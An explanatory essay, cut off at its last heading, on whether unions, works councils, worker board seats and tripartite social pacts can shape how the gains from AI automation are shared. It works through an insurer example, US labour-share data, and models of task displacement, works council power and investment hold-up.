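# Can Tripartite Bargaining Institutions Govern the Distribution of Gains from AI Automation?

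## Who bargains over automation, and where its gains can go

Workers and employers in most market economies have standing ways to negotiate over new technology. Unions bargain with employers over pay and conditions. Employees elect works councils at work, and in much of Europe they also hold some seats on company boards. National councils bring both sides together with the government. Many of these arrangements date from the first half of the twentieth century, and unions have long used them to argue over who gains when machines take over work. In the last few years, some unions have begun to do the same for AI.

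Tripartite bargaining may not suit AI automation. A company can rent AI software from a supplier on another continent, run it with very few local staff, and in many countries deal with no union. How much that matters depends on who takes part in each negotiation and what they have the power to decide.

Strictly speaking, "tripartite" means that government, employers' organisations and trade unions all take part. Only the national councils and the pacts they produce meet that definition. Collective bargaining, works councils and board seats involve only employers and workers, under rules set by the state. The term "bargaining institutions" covers both kinds.

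### Collective bargaining

Collective bargaining is negotiation between unions and one or more employers over pay and working conditions. The *Social Dialogue Report 2024* from the ILO, the United Nations' labour agency, classifies it by how many employers take part. In single-employer (or company) bargaining, one firm negotiates with its own workers' union. In multi-employer bargaining, a group of firms negotiates together, and the agreement covers many workplaces. Mixed systems settle some matters for the whole industry and leave the rest to each firm.

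Company bargaining takes place closest to where automation is introduced, so the union can find out which software the firm is buying and ask for a share of the savings from it. The union's leverage comes from its ability to strike, and once both sides have signed, courts or arbitrators can enforce the agreement. But the law often limits what employers must negotiate. In the United States, an employer has to negotiate over any "mandatory bargaining subject", chiefly pay, hours and conditions of employment, and may decline to discuss much else.

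Sectoral bargaining produces one agreement for a whole industry, such as insurance. An employers' association negotiates it with the union, and they typically set minimum pay and weekly hours. Insurers then owe their staff the same minimum, however good or bad their software is. A strike can hit the whole industry at once. In some countries the government can issue an extension, which makes the agreement binding on firms that did not sign it.

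Under centralized wage bargaining, national or industry-wide organisations make most of the decisions and single firms make few. These organisations can also set rules for how unions and employers deal with each other. *What Does Codetermination Do?* (Jäger, Noy and Schoefer, 2021) describes Sweden's Saltsjöbaden Agreement of 1938, in which unions and employer associations agreed to limit industrial action and work towards settlements acceptable to both. Organisations at this level can shape pay across a country, but they are far removed from decisions about which software a particular company uses.

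People often confuse two measures of how far bargaining reaches, union density and bargaining coverage. Density is the share of employees who are union members. Coverage is the share whose pay and conditions are set by a collective agreement, whether or not they are members. If one in five employees at a firm belongs to the union and the employer applies the industry agreement to everyone, density is 20% and coverage is 100%. If the firm later leaves the agreement, coverage can collapse even if no members leave the union. Across the rich countries of the OECD, coverage in 2019 was about twice density, as Cazes reports in *Social dialogue and collective bargaining in the age of artificial intelligence* (2023).

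### Works councils

A works council represents all the employees of a workplace, who elect it whether or not they belong to a union. Its powers come from statute and differ greatly between countries. Jäger and colleagues describe several levels of power. At the lowest, management must inform and consult the council before changing working hours or conditions, or before recruiting, transferring or dismissing people, but it can then go ahead without the council's agreement.

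At the next level of power, the council can go to court. Dutch councils have a right to advise on all major strategic decisions, and if the employer ignores their advice, they can appeal to a special chamber of the Amsterdam court. The chamber typically overturns only obviously negligent decisions. The highest level is co-decision, where the employer needs the representatives' agreement. Only Germany, Austria, the Netherlands and Sweden give shop-floor representatives this power. In Germany it covers working hours, leave arrangements, performance-related pay and the introduction of technology that monitors productivity. A German council can also veto a dismissal it considers unwarranted, which the firm can override only by going to a labour court.

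Works councils usually lack power over the wage level. In Germany they negotiate wages only where an industry agreement contains an "opening clause" that allows local deviations. They also can't strike, because the Works Constitution Act rules out industrial action between a council and its employer. So a German council can delay monitoring software but has no right to demand a raise in return for approving it, although both sides can still have wages in mind when they negotiate over the software.

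Employees with a legal right to a works council don't always have one. German employees may set one up in any establishment with five or more workers, but Jäger and colleagues cite research from the 1990s in which only about 20% of eligible establishments had one. These tended to be larger and older.

### Worker seats on company boards

Board-level codetermination gives employees a legal right to fill some seats on the company's supervisory board, which oversees the managers and considers the largest decisions. Worker directors have the same rights as other directors except where they have a direct conflict of interest. In Sweden, for instance, they may not take part when the board discusses collective bargaining or industrial action, which excludes them from the talks in which the company settles pay.

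Workers' representatives can vote on company boards, but in almost every country they are in the minority. According to Jäger and colleagues, the law usually reserves 20–40% of the seats for workers. German companies with 500 to 2,000 employees must give them a third. Above 2,000 employees the workers' share rises to half, but the shareholders' side has the tie-breaking vote, so it still wins if it votes together. Full parity, with no casting vote for shareholders, exists only in German coal, steel and mining firms with more than 1,000 employees. That rule dates from after the Second World War, when the occupying powers wanted to curb industry leaders with Nazi ties.

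A board seat lets a worker director learn about a large investment before managers have signed a contract and the works council has only the details left to discuss. The director may not be able to do much with that knowledge.

Neither institution has a real counterpart in the United States. The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 tightly limits joint management by workers and employers, which leaves collective bargaining as American employees' only option.

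### Tripartite councils and social pacts

The government has its own seat on economic and social councils and similar bodies. According to the ILO, 87% of its 187 member states have permanent national bodies for dialogue between employers, unions and usually government. Government representatives chair most of these bodies, and the labour ministry usually supplies the secretariat. Some of the bodies also admit civil society groups.

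These councils mostly issue advice. Their most significant product is the social pact, an agreement in which government, employers and unions commit to several policies at once. Governments and their partners signed around 80 of these between 2019 and 2024, many of them on labour law, taxes, pensions or the cost of living. Morocco's pacts of 2022 and 2024 raised the minimum wage and offered tax relief to low- and middle-income households. Because the state can change taxes and statutes, such pacts can offer things that a union bargaining with a single company could not ask for.

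A pact generally becomes law only if a government or parliament acts on it, which may not happen. In the ILO's survey, 56% of worker organisations and 45% of employer organisations were concerned that public authorities do not act constructively on what these bodies produce. Some agreements do lead to legislation, such as Spain's "Rider's Act", which recognised food-delivery riders for digital platforms as employees. But technology is seldom high on the agenda. Of more than 100 national and sectoral negotiations and agreements from 2022 and 2023 that the ILO reviewed, a quarter dealt with the digital or green transition, most of them in Europe.

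### Deployment and distribution

Automation at a company involves decisions about deployment and distribution. Deployment covers whether to use AI, on which tasks, with what human oversight and with how much monitoring of staff. Distribution concerns who receives the money or time that the technology saves.

Much of the writing on AI and unions is about deployment. Cazes lists what unions and employers' organisations can contribute: help in choosing and introducing the technologies, a view on training needs, and new rights such as a right to human oversight of automated decisions. These could matter a lot to someone whose work is graded by an algorithm, but they don't determine who receives the savings. An insurer could consult its workers fully on adopting AI, retrain everyone who stays and still pass all the gains to its shareholders.

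Conversely, a sectoral union may win a large raise but have no say over the software. Cazes also points to a practical obstacle to bargaining over deployment. The employer may be unable to tell the works council how a tool reaches its decisions, because the outside developer hasn't told the employer.

Control over automation and control over its gains are connected in practice. Workers who can delay a system can trade that power for money, and a firm that must share the savings has less reason to buy the system. But evidence that workers can influence whether a system is adopted doesn't prove that they can influence how the gains are shared, or vice versa.

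### One insurer, 20 million euros

Suppose an insurer employs 1,000 claims staff at an average cost of 60,000 euros a year, or 60 million in total. It buys an AI service that takes over a third of their work, for a gain of 20 million euros a year before fees. If the vendor charges 5 million, 15 million remains.

The insurer first saves time, which becomes money only if it stops paying for about 333 jobs or finds other profitable work for the people in them. Several parties have competing claims on the saving.

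| Where the gain can go | What it would mean here | Who can influence it |
|---|---|---|
| The AI vendor | A fee of 5 million a year | Management, in the purchase contract; worker directors if the contract reaches the board. The insurer's unions don't bargain with the vendor |
| Lower prices | Cheaper premiums for customers | Mainly competitors and regulators; worker directors have a vote on strategy |
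| Higher pay | The full 15 million would give the remaining 667 claims staff about 22,500 each | Company, sectoral or centralized bargaining; a works council only within narrow limits |
| Shorter hours | A cut from 36 to 32 hours at full pay for all 1,000 would use up 6.7 million | Collective bargaining over the length of the week; works councils over schedules |
| Retained jobs | Keeping 100 posts that the insurer no longer needs costs 6 million a year | Company agreements with job guarantees; works councils, through their rights over dismissals |
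| Profit | Whatever the others leave | Shareholders and managers; worker directors, usually as a minority |
| Tax | At a 30% rate, 4.5 million if the whole 15 million becomes profit | Parliament; tripartite councils can advise or strike a pact |

The level of bargaining affects who gets the gains. A company union can bargain directly over the insurer's 15 million saving. A sectoral union that wins a 3% raise across the industry gets the same percentage from this insurer as from a rival that never bought any AI. The rival's staff also get the raise, which a company deal would not have given them, but this insurer keeps most of its saving.

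Economists use two measures to describe who ends up with what. The labour share is the part of company or national income that goes to workers. For a company, the income in question is its value added: revenue minus what it pays other firms for goods and services. Say the insurer has a value added of 200 million euros and spends 120 million of that on staff, the 60 million for claims handlers included. Its labour share is 60%. The vendor's fee then lowers value added, since the insurer is paying another firm. Leaving aside interest and depreciation, the possible outcomes look like this:

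| Outcome (millions of euros) | Value added | Staff costs | Profit before tax | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 200 | 120 | 80 | 60% |
| 333 jobs go, shareholders keep the net gain | 195 | 100 | 95 | 51% |
| 333 jobs go, remaining staff get half the net gain | 195 | 107.5 | 87.5 | 55% |
| 333 jobs go, customers get the whole net gain | 180 | 100 | 80 | 56% |
| No jobs go, staff take the time as shorter hours | 195 | 120 | 75 | 62% |

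Rent sharing is the extent to which a firm's extra profit raises its workers' pay. If staff get half the net gain, rent sharing is 50 cents on the euro. If that money goes to the 667 claims handlers who remain, each gets about 11,000 euros more a year, which is a very good deal for them. The labour share still falls by five percentage points because 333 people have left the payroll. A union can therefore do well for incumbent workers (those already employed when the firm automates) who keep their jobs, while labour as a whole gets a smaller part of the company's income.

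When customers receive the whole gain, profit is unchanged, but the labour share still falls by more than four points. In the last row the labour share rises, but the insurer is paying 5 million a year for its employees' free time. No management would agree to that voluntarily, so there may be no gain to share if workers ask for all of it.

### The American labour share in 2026

The same ratio can be calculated for a whole country. In the third quarter of 2026, employee pay and benefits made up 49.6% of US gross domestic income, the total earned from producing the country's output, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). The year is on track to be the first since 1929 in which workers receive less than half. Their share in 1929, the first year on record, was 49.5%, according to the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis'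 *Shares of gross domestic income*.

The long series makes it hard to read the 49.6% as a larger-scale version of the insurer's second row, even though AI is spreading through offices at the same time. The share peaked at 58.4% in 1970 and had dropped to 52.2% by 2014, so about 70% of the decline to today's figure had already happened eight years before ChatGPT appeared. In 2024 the share was 51.9%, barely different from a decade earlier.

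Recently, though, the labor share has fallen quickly. Fortune (2026) puts it at 51.4% for the third quarter of 2025, down 1.8 points from a year earlier. No drop from one annual average to the next has been that large since 1946. AI could be part of the reason, and Scheid (2026) expects that its adoption could push the share lower still (*Labor share of economic growth hits new low*). But several other factors may also have contributed.

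Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, says in *‘I don’t think there’s a floor’* (Roytburg, 2026) that the productivity gains behind the record low in U.S. workers' share of national income largely predate the AI boom. He credits a decade of older automation, restraint in hiring after the pandemic, and capital spending. Oil-driven inflation also erased the 2.6% rise in compensation in the second quarter. *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Axios, 2026) reports that workers' bargaining position has worsened markedly since the pandemic, when employers scrambled for staff.

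Profits have also jumped in industries that have little to do with automating office work. Baker (2026), in *Surprise! Profit Share Hits Another Record High*, finds that between 2019 and the second quarter of 2026, profits rose 590% in fossil fuels and 292% in chemicals (mostly drugs), while the economy grew 53.5% without adjusting for inflation. Profits of computer and electronics makers rose 303%. Some of that increase surely comes from selling equipment for AI, and those profits would lower the national labour share even if no insurer had yet replaced a claims handler.

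Measurement problems also make the fall in the labour share harder to interpret. Gross domestic income includes the rent that homeowners notionally pay themselves, so a housing shortage can lower the labour share. The technology think tank ITIF notes that rental income grew by 92% between early 2015 and early 2026, while wages and salaries grew by 68%. Housing can't explain the whole decline, since corporate profits rose from 6% of gross domestic income in 1980 to nearly 12% in 2025, on Fortune's figures. International Business Times' *American Workers Are Getting The Smallest Share Of Economic Output* (2026) reports that economists also disagree about how much of the long decline comes from changes in how businesses record their income. The level of the labour share also depends on the definition. The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second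 quarter 2026* measures the nonfarm business sector instead and puts the share about three points higher, also a record low.

The labour share can shrink without wages falling, because profits can grow faster than wages. To attribute the decline to AI, economists would have to show that the labour share fell further in companies that adopted AI than in similar companies that did not.

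## The case that bargaining can steer AI and share its gains

Supporters of bargaining think AI's effect on the labour share depends on what employers choose to use it for, and they expect employers to choose differently when workers have a say. Gilbert Houngbo, who heads the ILO, writes in its *A moment of choice* (2026): "Technology alone does not determine outcomes. Policies and institutions do." He cites the industrial revolution, which at first brought longer hours and stagnant wages. Its gains spread only later, with the help of unions, collective bargaining and social protection.

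Houngbo has also told employers that workers should receive AI's productivity gains through better wages and stronger protections, according to HCAMag's *ILO urges employers to share AI's productivity gains with employees*. K Thanaletchimi, president of the Singaporean union confederation NTUC, made a similar appeal at the ILO's conference in June (USE, 2026). In the United States, the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank, worked with the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, on *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI*. They argue that workers need "countervailing power" against employers, and that unions have already used bargaining to win limits on surveillance and protection against job losses.

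These groups rely on workers' knowledge of their jobs, the cost of displacing people, common rules for an industry, and power over profits. All four mechanisms depend on firms having a real choice about what kind of AI to use.

### Technology as a choice

*Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) illustrates that choice with aircraft mechanics. An airline could buy a system of helmet cameras and sensors that guides an untrained person through each repair. Or it could buy an AI assistant that reads a trained mechanic's photographs and measurements, suggests tests and fills in the paperwork. Either tool could cut maintenance costs, but the helmet system makes a mechanic's training less valuable and the assistant makes it more valuable.

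*Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) explains the economics behind this. A country's wage bill equals its value added times the labour share. Automation raises value added, which increases demand for workers in the remaining tasks (the "productivity effect"). It also takes tasks away from workers, which lowers the labour share (the "displacement effect"). If the displacement effect is larger, the wage bill falls even though the economy produces more. New tasks that people do better than machines push the labour share back up.

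Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that displacement reduced US labour demand by 0.48% a year between 1947 and 1987, while new tasks raised it by 0.47% a year. Between 1987 and 2017, displacement rose to 0.7% a year and the contribution of new tasks fell to 0.35%. So the balance between displacement and new tasks can change substantially within a few decades. They infer these figures from changes in industries' labour shares that wages and capital costs don't explain, so some of what they count as displacement may have other causes.

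Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that firms choose the wrong kind of technology partly because some managers automate to depend less on unionised staff or to weaken the union itself. Software developers then build what those managers want to buy. The AI field's focus on artificial general intelligence, meaning machines that outperform people at most work, also encourages automation.

Their support for bargaining is much weaker than their support for steering technology. Worker voice is one of the nine policies they propose, which also include tax reform, antitrust enforcement and public spending on AI for teachers and health workers. They say only that formal channels for worker input "could prove valuable". They also assumed in February 2026 that general AI was a distant prospect. If AI soon does most expert work without supervision, there will be fewer tools like the mechanic's assistant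 to choose from.

### What workers know

A claims handler knows which kinds of water damage the software will misjudge and which signs of fraud never appear on the form. The insurer needs that knowledge to set up the system well. But a handler who shares it may be helping to abolish their own job, and so has good reason to say little. If an enforceable promise guarantees that nobody who helps will lose their job or pay, handlers no longer have that reason to stay silent.

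Freeman and Lazear (1995), in *An Economic Analysis of Works Councils*, analyze a similar problem with fringe benefits. Management asks employees how much pay they would give up for a benefit. Those who love the benefit have reason to pretend that they only like it, because management could use an honest answer to cut their wages as far as they would tolerate. Management therefore learns nothing, and the two sides miss a deal that both would prefer. Workers will answer truthfully if they have some control over how management uses the information, and a works council can give them that control.

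Workers also need information from management. If the insurer says it must automate or close, staff who can't check this may give way when the company is doing well, or resist when it is in trouble. A council that sees the accounts can tell the difference. Freeman and Lazear find that managers left to themselves would open the books too rarely, because if they opened them only in bad years, workers would infer that all the other years were good. Several managers interviewed for their research praised councils for making bad news credible, but none praised them for helping workers claim more in good times.

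The ILO expects the same benefit from involving workers in AI projects, because workers know the tasks. However, firms can now get some of that knowledge without asking workers for it. Acemoglu and colleagues note that companies increasingly train AI on records of their employees' expert work. An insurer with ten years of claims files and recorded calls may not need much cooperation from its claims handlers. Workers then have something to bargain with only if they know things the records don't contain, or if their agreement also covers what the employer may do with the records.

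### So-so automation

Acemoglu and Restrepo use the term "so-so technologies" for automation that displaces workers but raises productivity very little. Acemoglu's examples in Robohub's *Study finds stronger links between automation and inequality* are self-checkout tills and automated menus on airline phone lines. Both save the company a little money and shift much of the work to the customer. Automation that raises productivity a lot threatens workers less overall, because large savings increase demand for the work that remains.

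Bargaining can discourage so-so automation by making firms pay for displacement. The insurer with 1,000 claims staff, for example, can choose between two AI systems that would each replace 333 people and save 20 million euros a year in wages. The good one costs 5 million a year. The mediocre one costs 18 million, including the staff time needed to correct its errors. A union agreement gives everyone who loses their job a year's pay, which totals 20 million, or 4 million a year when the insurer spreads it over five years.

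| Millions of euros a year | Mediocre system | Good system |
|---|---|---|
| Wages saved | 20 | 20 |
| Cost of the system | 18 | 5 |
| Saving without severance pay | 2 | 15 |
| Severance pay, spread over five years | 4 | 4 |
| Saving with severance pay | −2 | 11 |

Without the agreement, the insurer would profit from either system, saving 10 million over five years with the mediocre one. If the displaced handlers each take a year to find equally good work, they lose 20 million, so the insurer and its workers together are 10 million worse off. With the agreement, the insurer drops the mediocre system and still buys the good one. But severance of four years' pay would cost 16 million a year and stop the insurer from buying the good system too.

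Higher wages have the opposite effect. If the union wins a 10% raise and no severance pay, the 333 jobs cost 22 million a year, and the saving from the mediocre system doubles to 4 million. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025) show in *Automation and Rent Dissipation* that firms target such jobs for automation, because workers in them earn "rents", or pay above what they could get elsewhere. Suppose a handler earns 66,000 euros but would earn 60,000 at another firm. Software that does the job for 63,000 saves the insurer 3,000, but the economy spends 63,000 to free up labour worth 60,000.

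*Automation and Rent Dissipation* estimates that this cancelled out 60–90% of the productivity gains from automation in the United States between 1980 and 2016. It also attributes 52% of the rise in inequality between groups of workers to automation, with the loss of rents responsible for about a fifth of that contribution. This supports the idea that firms often automate too much, but it is also a problem for unions that bargain only over pay, because an agreement that raises wages without restricting dismissals gives the employer more reason to buy so-so software.

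Labour scarcity also matters. Where wages are high because workers are hard to find, Acemoglu and Restrepo expect automation to raise productivity more and displaced workers to fare better. They suggest this may be why robots seem to have had better effects in Germany than in the United States, so German works councils may not fully explain the difference.

### One rule for an industry

An insurer that pays to support workers displaced by AI may lose business to a rival that doesn't. Wage cuts create the same pressure. If one company cuts its claims handlers' pay by 10%, it saves 6 million euros a year and can lower its premiums. Its competitors then have to cut pay too or find savings elsewhere. No single union can easily prevent this, because a generous agreement at one firm gives its rivals an advantage.

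If an agreement covers the whole insurance industry, every insurer owes the same minimum wage and severance pay, so none can undercut the others on either. They have to compete through better service, training or software instead. Equitable Growth's *Boosting U.S. worker power and voice in the AI-enabled workplace* describes such standards as "productive constraints" that push employers to invest in their workers' skills and discretion. The Center for American Progress' *Sectoral Bargaining Is Key to Protecting Workers During AI Transition* likewise argues that high union membership is sometimes not enough and that industry-wide agreements can help.

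However, a common wage doesn't steer firms towards any particular kind of AI. Once an insurer can no longer save money by cutting pay, automation is one of the ways it can still reduce labour costs. To favour tools that make workers more valuable, the agreement needs rules on displacement or training. A foreign competitor outside the agreement could also still undercut all the firms it covers.

### Power over profits

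Without a union, a claims handler who asks for part of the AI saving can threaten only to resign, which is a weak threat when the insurer is trying to cut 333 posts. Handlers have more bargaining power if they can all stop work together. If a strike would cost the insurer 10 million euros, management would do better to concede any smaller amount from its 15 million euro saving than to let the strike go ahead.

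This is what the Economic Policy Institute means by countervailing power. It is the only one of the four mechanisms that gives workers a direct claim on profits, and they can use it without making the company more productive. The amount they can win depends on how much damage they could do by withdrawing their labour.

AI can reduce that damage. The more claims the software handles, the longer the insurer can operate without its staff. Acemoglu and colleagues add that cheap AI surveillance lets managers enforce effort directly, so they have less need to motivate workers by sharing profits. A union therefore has good reason to negotiate before a system is running, while the company still depends on the workers it hopes to replace.

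### Why firms prefer weak works councils

Freeman and Lazear's model explains why employers left to choose would give works councils too little power, or not set them up at all, even if workers' knowledge makes AI projects more successful.

Let *x* be the amount of power a council has. *R(x)* is the joint surplus, meaning what the firm and its workers earn together above what they could earn elsewhere. It rises at first, because the council improves decisions, and then falls as management loses too much control. The workers' share of the surplus, *τ(x)*, rises throughout, because a more powerful council can always bargain for more. The firm keeps the rest, so it chooses *x* to maximise:

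[1 − τ(x)] × R(x)

The firm stops adding power when the growth in the surplus no longer makes up for the larger share that goes to workers. At that point:

R′(x) = τ′(x) × R(x) / [1 − τ(x)]

The right-hand side is positive, so the surplus is still rising when the firm stops. In a numerical example, power ranges from 0 to 12, with *R(x)* = 100 + 12*x* − *x*² in millions of euros and *τ(x)* = 0.15 + 0.05*x*.

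| Council power | Joint surplus | Workers' share | Workers receive | Firm keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no council) | 100 | 15% | 15 | 85 |
| 2 (best for the firm) | 120 | 25% | 30 | 90 |
| 6 (largest surplus) | 136 | 45% | 61.2 | 74.8 |
| 10 (best for workers) | 120 | 65% | 78 | 42 |

The firm picks a power level of 2, where both sides of the equation equal 8. Moving to 6 would add 16 million to the surplus but cost the firm 15.2 million. If workers chose, they would go past 6 to about 10, which would shrink the surplus again.

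Now suppose that elections, meetings and councillors' time cost 8 million a year, which comes out of the surplus before the two sides divide it. The firm then keeps at most about 84 million with a council, compared with 85 million without one. The argument for a legal mandate is that the firm will therefore not set up a council, even though one with a power of 6 would leave a joint surplus of 128 million instead of 100 million.

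Freeman and Lazear think the model fits what happened in the United States in the 1920s. Many firms voluntarily set up councils, which at their peak covered about 10% of workers in manufacturing, mining, transport and utilities. Most firms later abandoned them. Some managers complained that workers didn't really cooperate, and workers complained that they had no real power. When business worsened, many companies withdrew the councils' limited rights and imposed wage and job cuts.

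In principle, the two sides could reach the largest surplus without a law. Workers gain 31.2 million when the council's power rises from 2 to 6, so they could pay the firm the 15.2 million it loses and keep 16 million. Freeman and Lazear assume that workers can't make such payments. That seems reasonable for a company with thousands of employees, who would have to collect the money and trust management not to take the power back later.

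A bigger problem is that no government knows the shape of *R(x)*. Freeman and Lazear suggest that a compromise between what employers and workers want will tend to be closer to the best level than either side's own choice. They leave open whether politicians would find a better compromise than the two sides could negotiate. So the model supports giving councils more power than firms would voluntarily give them, but it can't show whether a veto over AI systems would be too much power.

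The conflict over power would disappear if someone outside the firm fixed how the surplus is divided. With the workers' share held at 25%, both sides would want the council to have a power of 6, where the firm would keep 102 million and workers 34 million. Freeman and Lazear use this to explain why councils are most common in countries with relatively centralized wage bargaining. In practice, centralized bargaining doesn't fully settle pay. German managers described councils that traded their say over holiday dates for pay above the industry agreement.

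### Strengthening institutions or rebuilding them

Supporters disagree about whether today's institutions are adequate. Many in Europe take the institutions as given and worry about expertise. Cedefop (2026), the EU's vocational training agency, describes a June seminar where unions, employers and governments set up action groups on AI. The groups are to review existing guidelines, find new approaches to collective bargaining, build shared expertise and reach small firms and the self-employed.

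The ILO goes somewhat further: it wants managers and worker representatives trained to understand AI systems, and it suggests that dedicated AI committees, monitoring bodies or ethics councils may be necessary. It also proposes "data trusts", which could let outsiders check a vendor's system without exposing trade secrets. So far, national and sectoral dialogue has seldom dealt with AI.

American supporters want to rebuild bargaining first. The Roosevelt Institute's *Good Labor Policy Is Good Technology Policy* (2024) argues that broader rights to organise and bargain are a better response to workplace technology than rules for each new tool alone. The Economic Policy Institute's *A worker-centered approach to policy in the era of AI* calls on Congress to pass the PRO Act, which would make it easier to form unions. Celine McNicholas, the Economic Policy Institute's policy director, warns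 in a statement that focusing too much on AI deployment would suit exploitative employers by distracting from these older reforms.

A German works council can hire an expert and start negotiating over a system its employer plans to buy. Most American workers would first need to unionize, and their employers can install the software in the meantime.

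## The case that bargaining over technology costs more than it shares

Many German employers object to works councils' broad rights over digital systems and to slow proceedings before the conciliation board, which rules when a council and an employer can't agree, according to a summary by the lawyers' association Deutscher Juristentag (2026). They also argue that if bargaining slows AI down or makes companies invest less in it, workers could lose more in future pay and jobs than they win in the negotiation.

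### What employers ask for

Germany needs AI to fix its productivity problem and does not have an employment problem because of it, according to a joint statement by the country's digital minister and Rainer Dulger, who heads the German employers' confederation BDA (*Germany must move from being a spectator to becoming a leader*, 2026). Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Arbeitgeber* describes changes to the law on works councils that the confederation proposed in September. Negotiations would have deadlines, and in urgent cases an employer could act provisionally without the council's consent. If talks about a plant closure or layoffs ran past the deadline, management could decide alone, and the council could review the decision afterwards. Dulger argues that jobs are also at risk when companies lose orders and digitalisation drags on.

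The employers' confederation BDA supports some bargaining over AI. In *KI am Arbeitsplatz* (2026), it rejects new EU rules on AI at work and asks that collective agreements take precedence over them, arguing that unions and employers know their own industry's needs. But in its *Stellungnahme zum Kommissionsvorschlag zur Vereinfachung der Umsetzung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), BDA asks the EU to delete a paragraph of the AI Act that requires employers to inform staff before using a high-risk system. Employers say the requirement duplicates other laws. BDA and the union confederation DGB have since agreed on a joint position on AI's opportunities, but not on codetermination, according to *DGB und BDA einigen sich bei KI-Papier nicht auf Mitbestimmung* (2026).

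Works councils probably don't explain much of Germany's slow adoption of AI. *KI am Arbeitsplatz* reports that only 37% of German companies use AI, but the obstacles it lists are data protection (85% of companies), fear of further legal restrictions (81%) and unclear rules (76%). Only 7% of German workplaces have a works council, according to research by an employer-linked institute cited in Ostfriesen-Zeitung. Those are mostly at large companies, where one delay can affect thousands of people, but most companies without AI have no council that could have delayed it. The union-linked Hans-Böckler-Stiftung's *Mitbestimmte Unternehmen sind bei Digitalisierung erfolgreicher* maintains that companies with codetermination do better at digitalisation.

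In South Korea, employers are more worried about the size of union demands. Sohn Kyung-shik, chairman of the Korea Enterprises Federation, told the International Labour Conference in June that unions at major companies were demanding excessive bonuses. Nam (2026), in *KEF chairman urges cooperative labor relations in AI transformation at ILO*, links the remark to disputes at Samsung Electronics. Sohn said such demands would weaken companies' long-term growth and widen wage gaps, since most of these workers are already well paid.

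Sohn also wanted looser protection for permanent employees and more flexible working hours, according to Herald Business' *Korean business community representative addresses ILO General Conference*. Sohn argued that social dialogue should concentrate on supporting innovation and helping people change jobs, and that it can't last if it burdens only one side. In return, Sohn said, companies should do everything they can to keep employment stable. The point about wage gaps is a serious challenge for supporters of bargaining, because what a company union wins doesn't reach people who have lost their jobs to AI or anyone at companies without AI profits.

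### An investment of 100 that returns 130

The hold-up problem is economists' more precise version of the claim that bargaining weakens growth. It arises when whoever pays for an investment can't collect all of its benefits.

Suppose a company can spend 100 on a system that will return 130. Together, the company and its workers would be 30 better off. But once the company has paid, it can't get the 100 back, and the workers can threaten to strike unless they receive half of the 130. The company would then keep 65 and lose 35. If it expects this, it won't invest, and the workers will get nothing. If workers can claim half the return, the company will invest only in projects that return at least 200. It will invest in the project that returns 130 only if it expects workers to claim less than about 23%.

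Grout (1984), in *Investment and Wages in the Absence of Binding Contracts*, showed that without a binding contract, a union with any power at all lowers investment. The company behaves as if equipment cost more than its purchase price, and this implicit cost rises with the union's power. It also depends on what the company could get by selling the equipment. In the simplest case, with purchase price *p*, resale value *r* and a workers' share *s* of whatever the two sides bargain over:

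Implicit cost = (p − s × r) / (1 − s)

If the system in the example has no resale value, its implicit cost is 200. If the company can sell it for 80, the two sides bargain only over the remaining 50, because the company can get 80 without any agreement. It then receives 80 plus 25, or 105, and invests. At a resale value of 100, the workers' bargaining power no longer deters investment.

Companies rent much of their AI, which makes hold-up less of a problem. The insurer can cancel its service and stop paying the fee of 5 million euros a year, so its workers can bargain only over the remaining 15 million a year. But it can't recover the cost of connecting the service to its records and testing it. If the system lasts five years, it saves 75 million after fees, and workers who take half leave the insurer with 37.5 million. The insurer won't go ahead if the set-up costs 40 million, but if it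 costs 10 million, the insurer still makes 27.5 million. Hold-up is therefore a bigger threat to custom-built systems and data centres than to subscriptions.

Grout also found that too much power can leave a union worse off. Say a company has four possible projects that each cost 100, have no resale value, and return 130, 150, 180 and 220.

| Workers' share of returns | Projects the company starts | Workers receive | Company's profit |
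|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 136 | 144 |
| 30% | 3 | 165 | 85 |
| 40% | 2 | 160 | 40 |
| 50% | 1 | 110 | 10 |
| 60% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A union that understood this would stop at about a third, even if it could force the company to pay more. The example leaves out anything workers contribute to a project's success. If their knowledge of the job raised every return by a fifth, the company would start more projects at most of these shares.

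### Agreeing before the money is spent

The result depends on workers claiming part of the whole 130 and ignoring what the company spent. If both sides agree to let the company recover its 100 first, they split the remaining 30, and the company ends up with 115 and invests. Unions often have good reason to bargain this way, since their members may want to work there for another twenty years. The company can also invest in stages and hold back the next stage if the union took too much of the last. But this works less well when the investment replaces the people who are bargaining, such as the 333 departing claims handlers, who have no stake in the insurer's next project.

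A more direct solution is a contract. *Competition and Hold-ups* notes that economists generally trace the problem to incomplete contracts, which leave part of the future division of gains open. If the company and the union agree on the division before the company spends anything, and neither can reopen it, the company knows what share it will keep.

The formula needs to split the profit after costs, which gives each side 15 if they share it equally. An equal split of the gross return would leave the company with 65, less than the 100 it spent, so signing that formula in advance wouldn't help. The agreement must also last long enough for the company to recover its costs. A two-year agreement can protect a system that pays for itself in two years, but if the system needs five, the union can make a new claim when most of the cost is still outstanding. And because the company keeps the accounts,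 it could exaggerate the costs deducted before the split, so workers would need a way to check them.

Contracts that the parties can renegotiate may still lead to efficient investment. *Simple Efficient Contracts in Complex Environments* examines a contract in which one party sets the terms of trade and the other has a permanent option to trade on them. Efficient investment is then generally possible but not guaranteed, because renegotiation can also end in other ways.

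Companies might sometimes invest more when they bargain over wages after investing. *Is investment always lower, if it precedes the wage bargain?* considers companies that buy equipment to signal their productivity to job seekers. An insurer trying to cut a third of its claims staff has little reason to send that signal.

Hold-up can hurt workers too. A claims handler might spend a year learning to supervise software that only their employer, an insurer, uses. No other employer would pay for that skill, so the insurer could then refuse the raise it had promised. Handlers who expect this won't learn the software. A binding agreement would protect their investment as well as the insurer's.

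Hold-up is therefore an argument against leaving the division of gains open until after the investment, much more than against bargaining beforehand. It also applies mainly to workers who can make a credible threat over pay. German works councils can't strike, and studies have not found that worker board seats reduce investment.

### When the investment can go abroad

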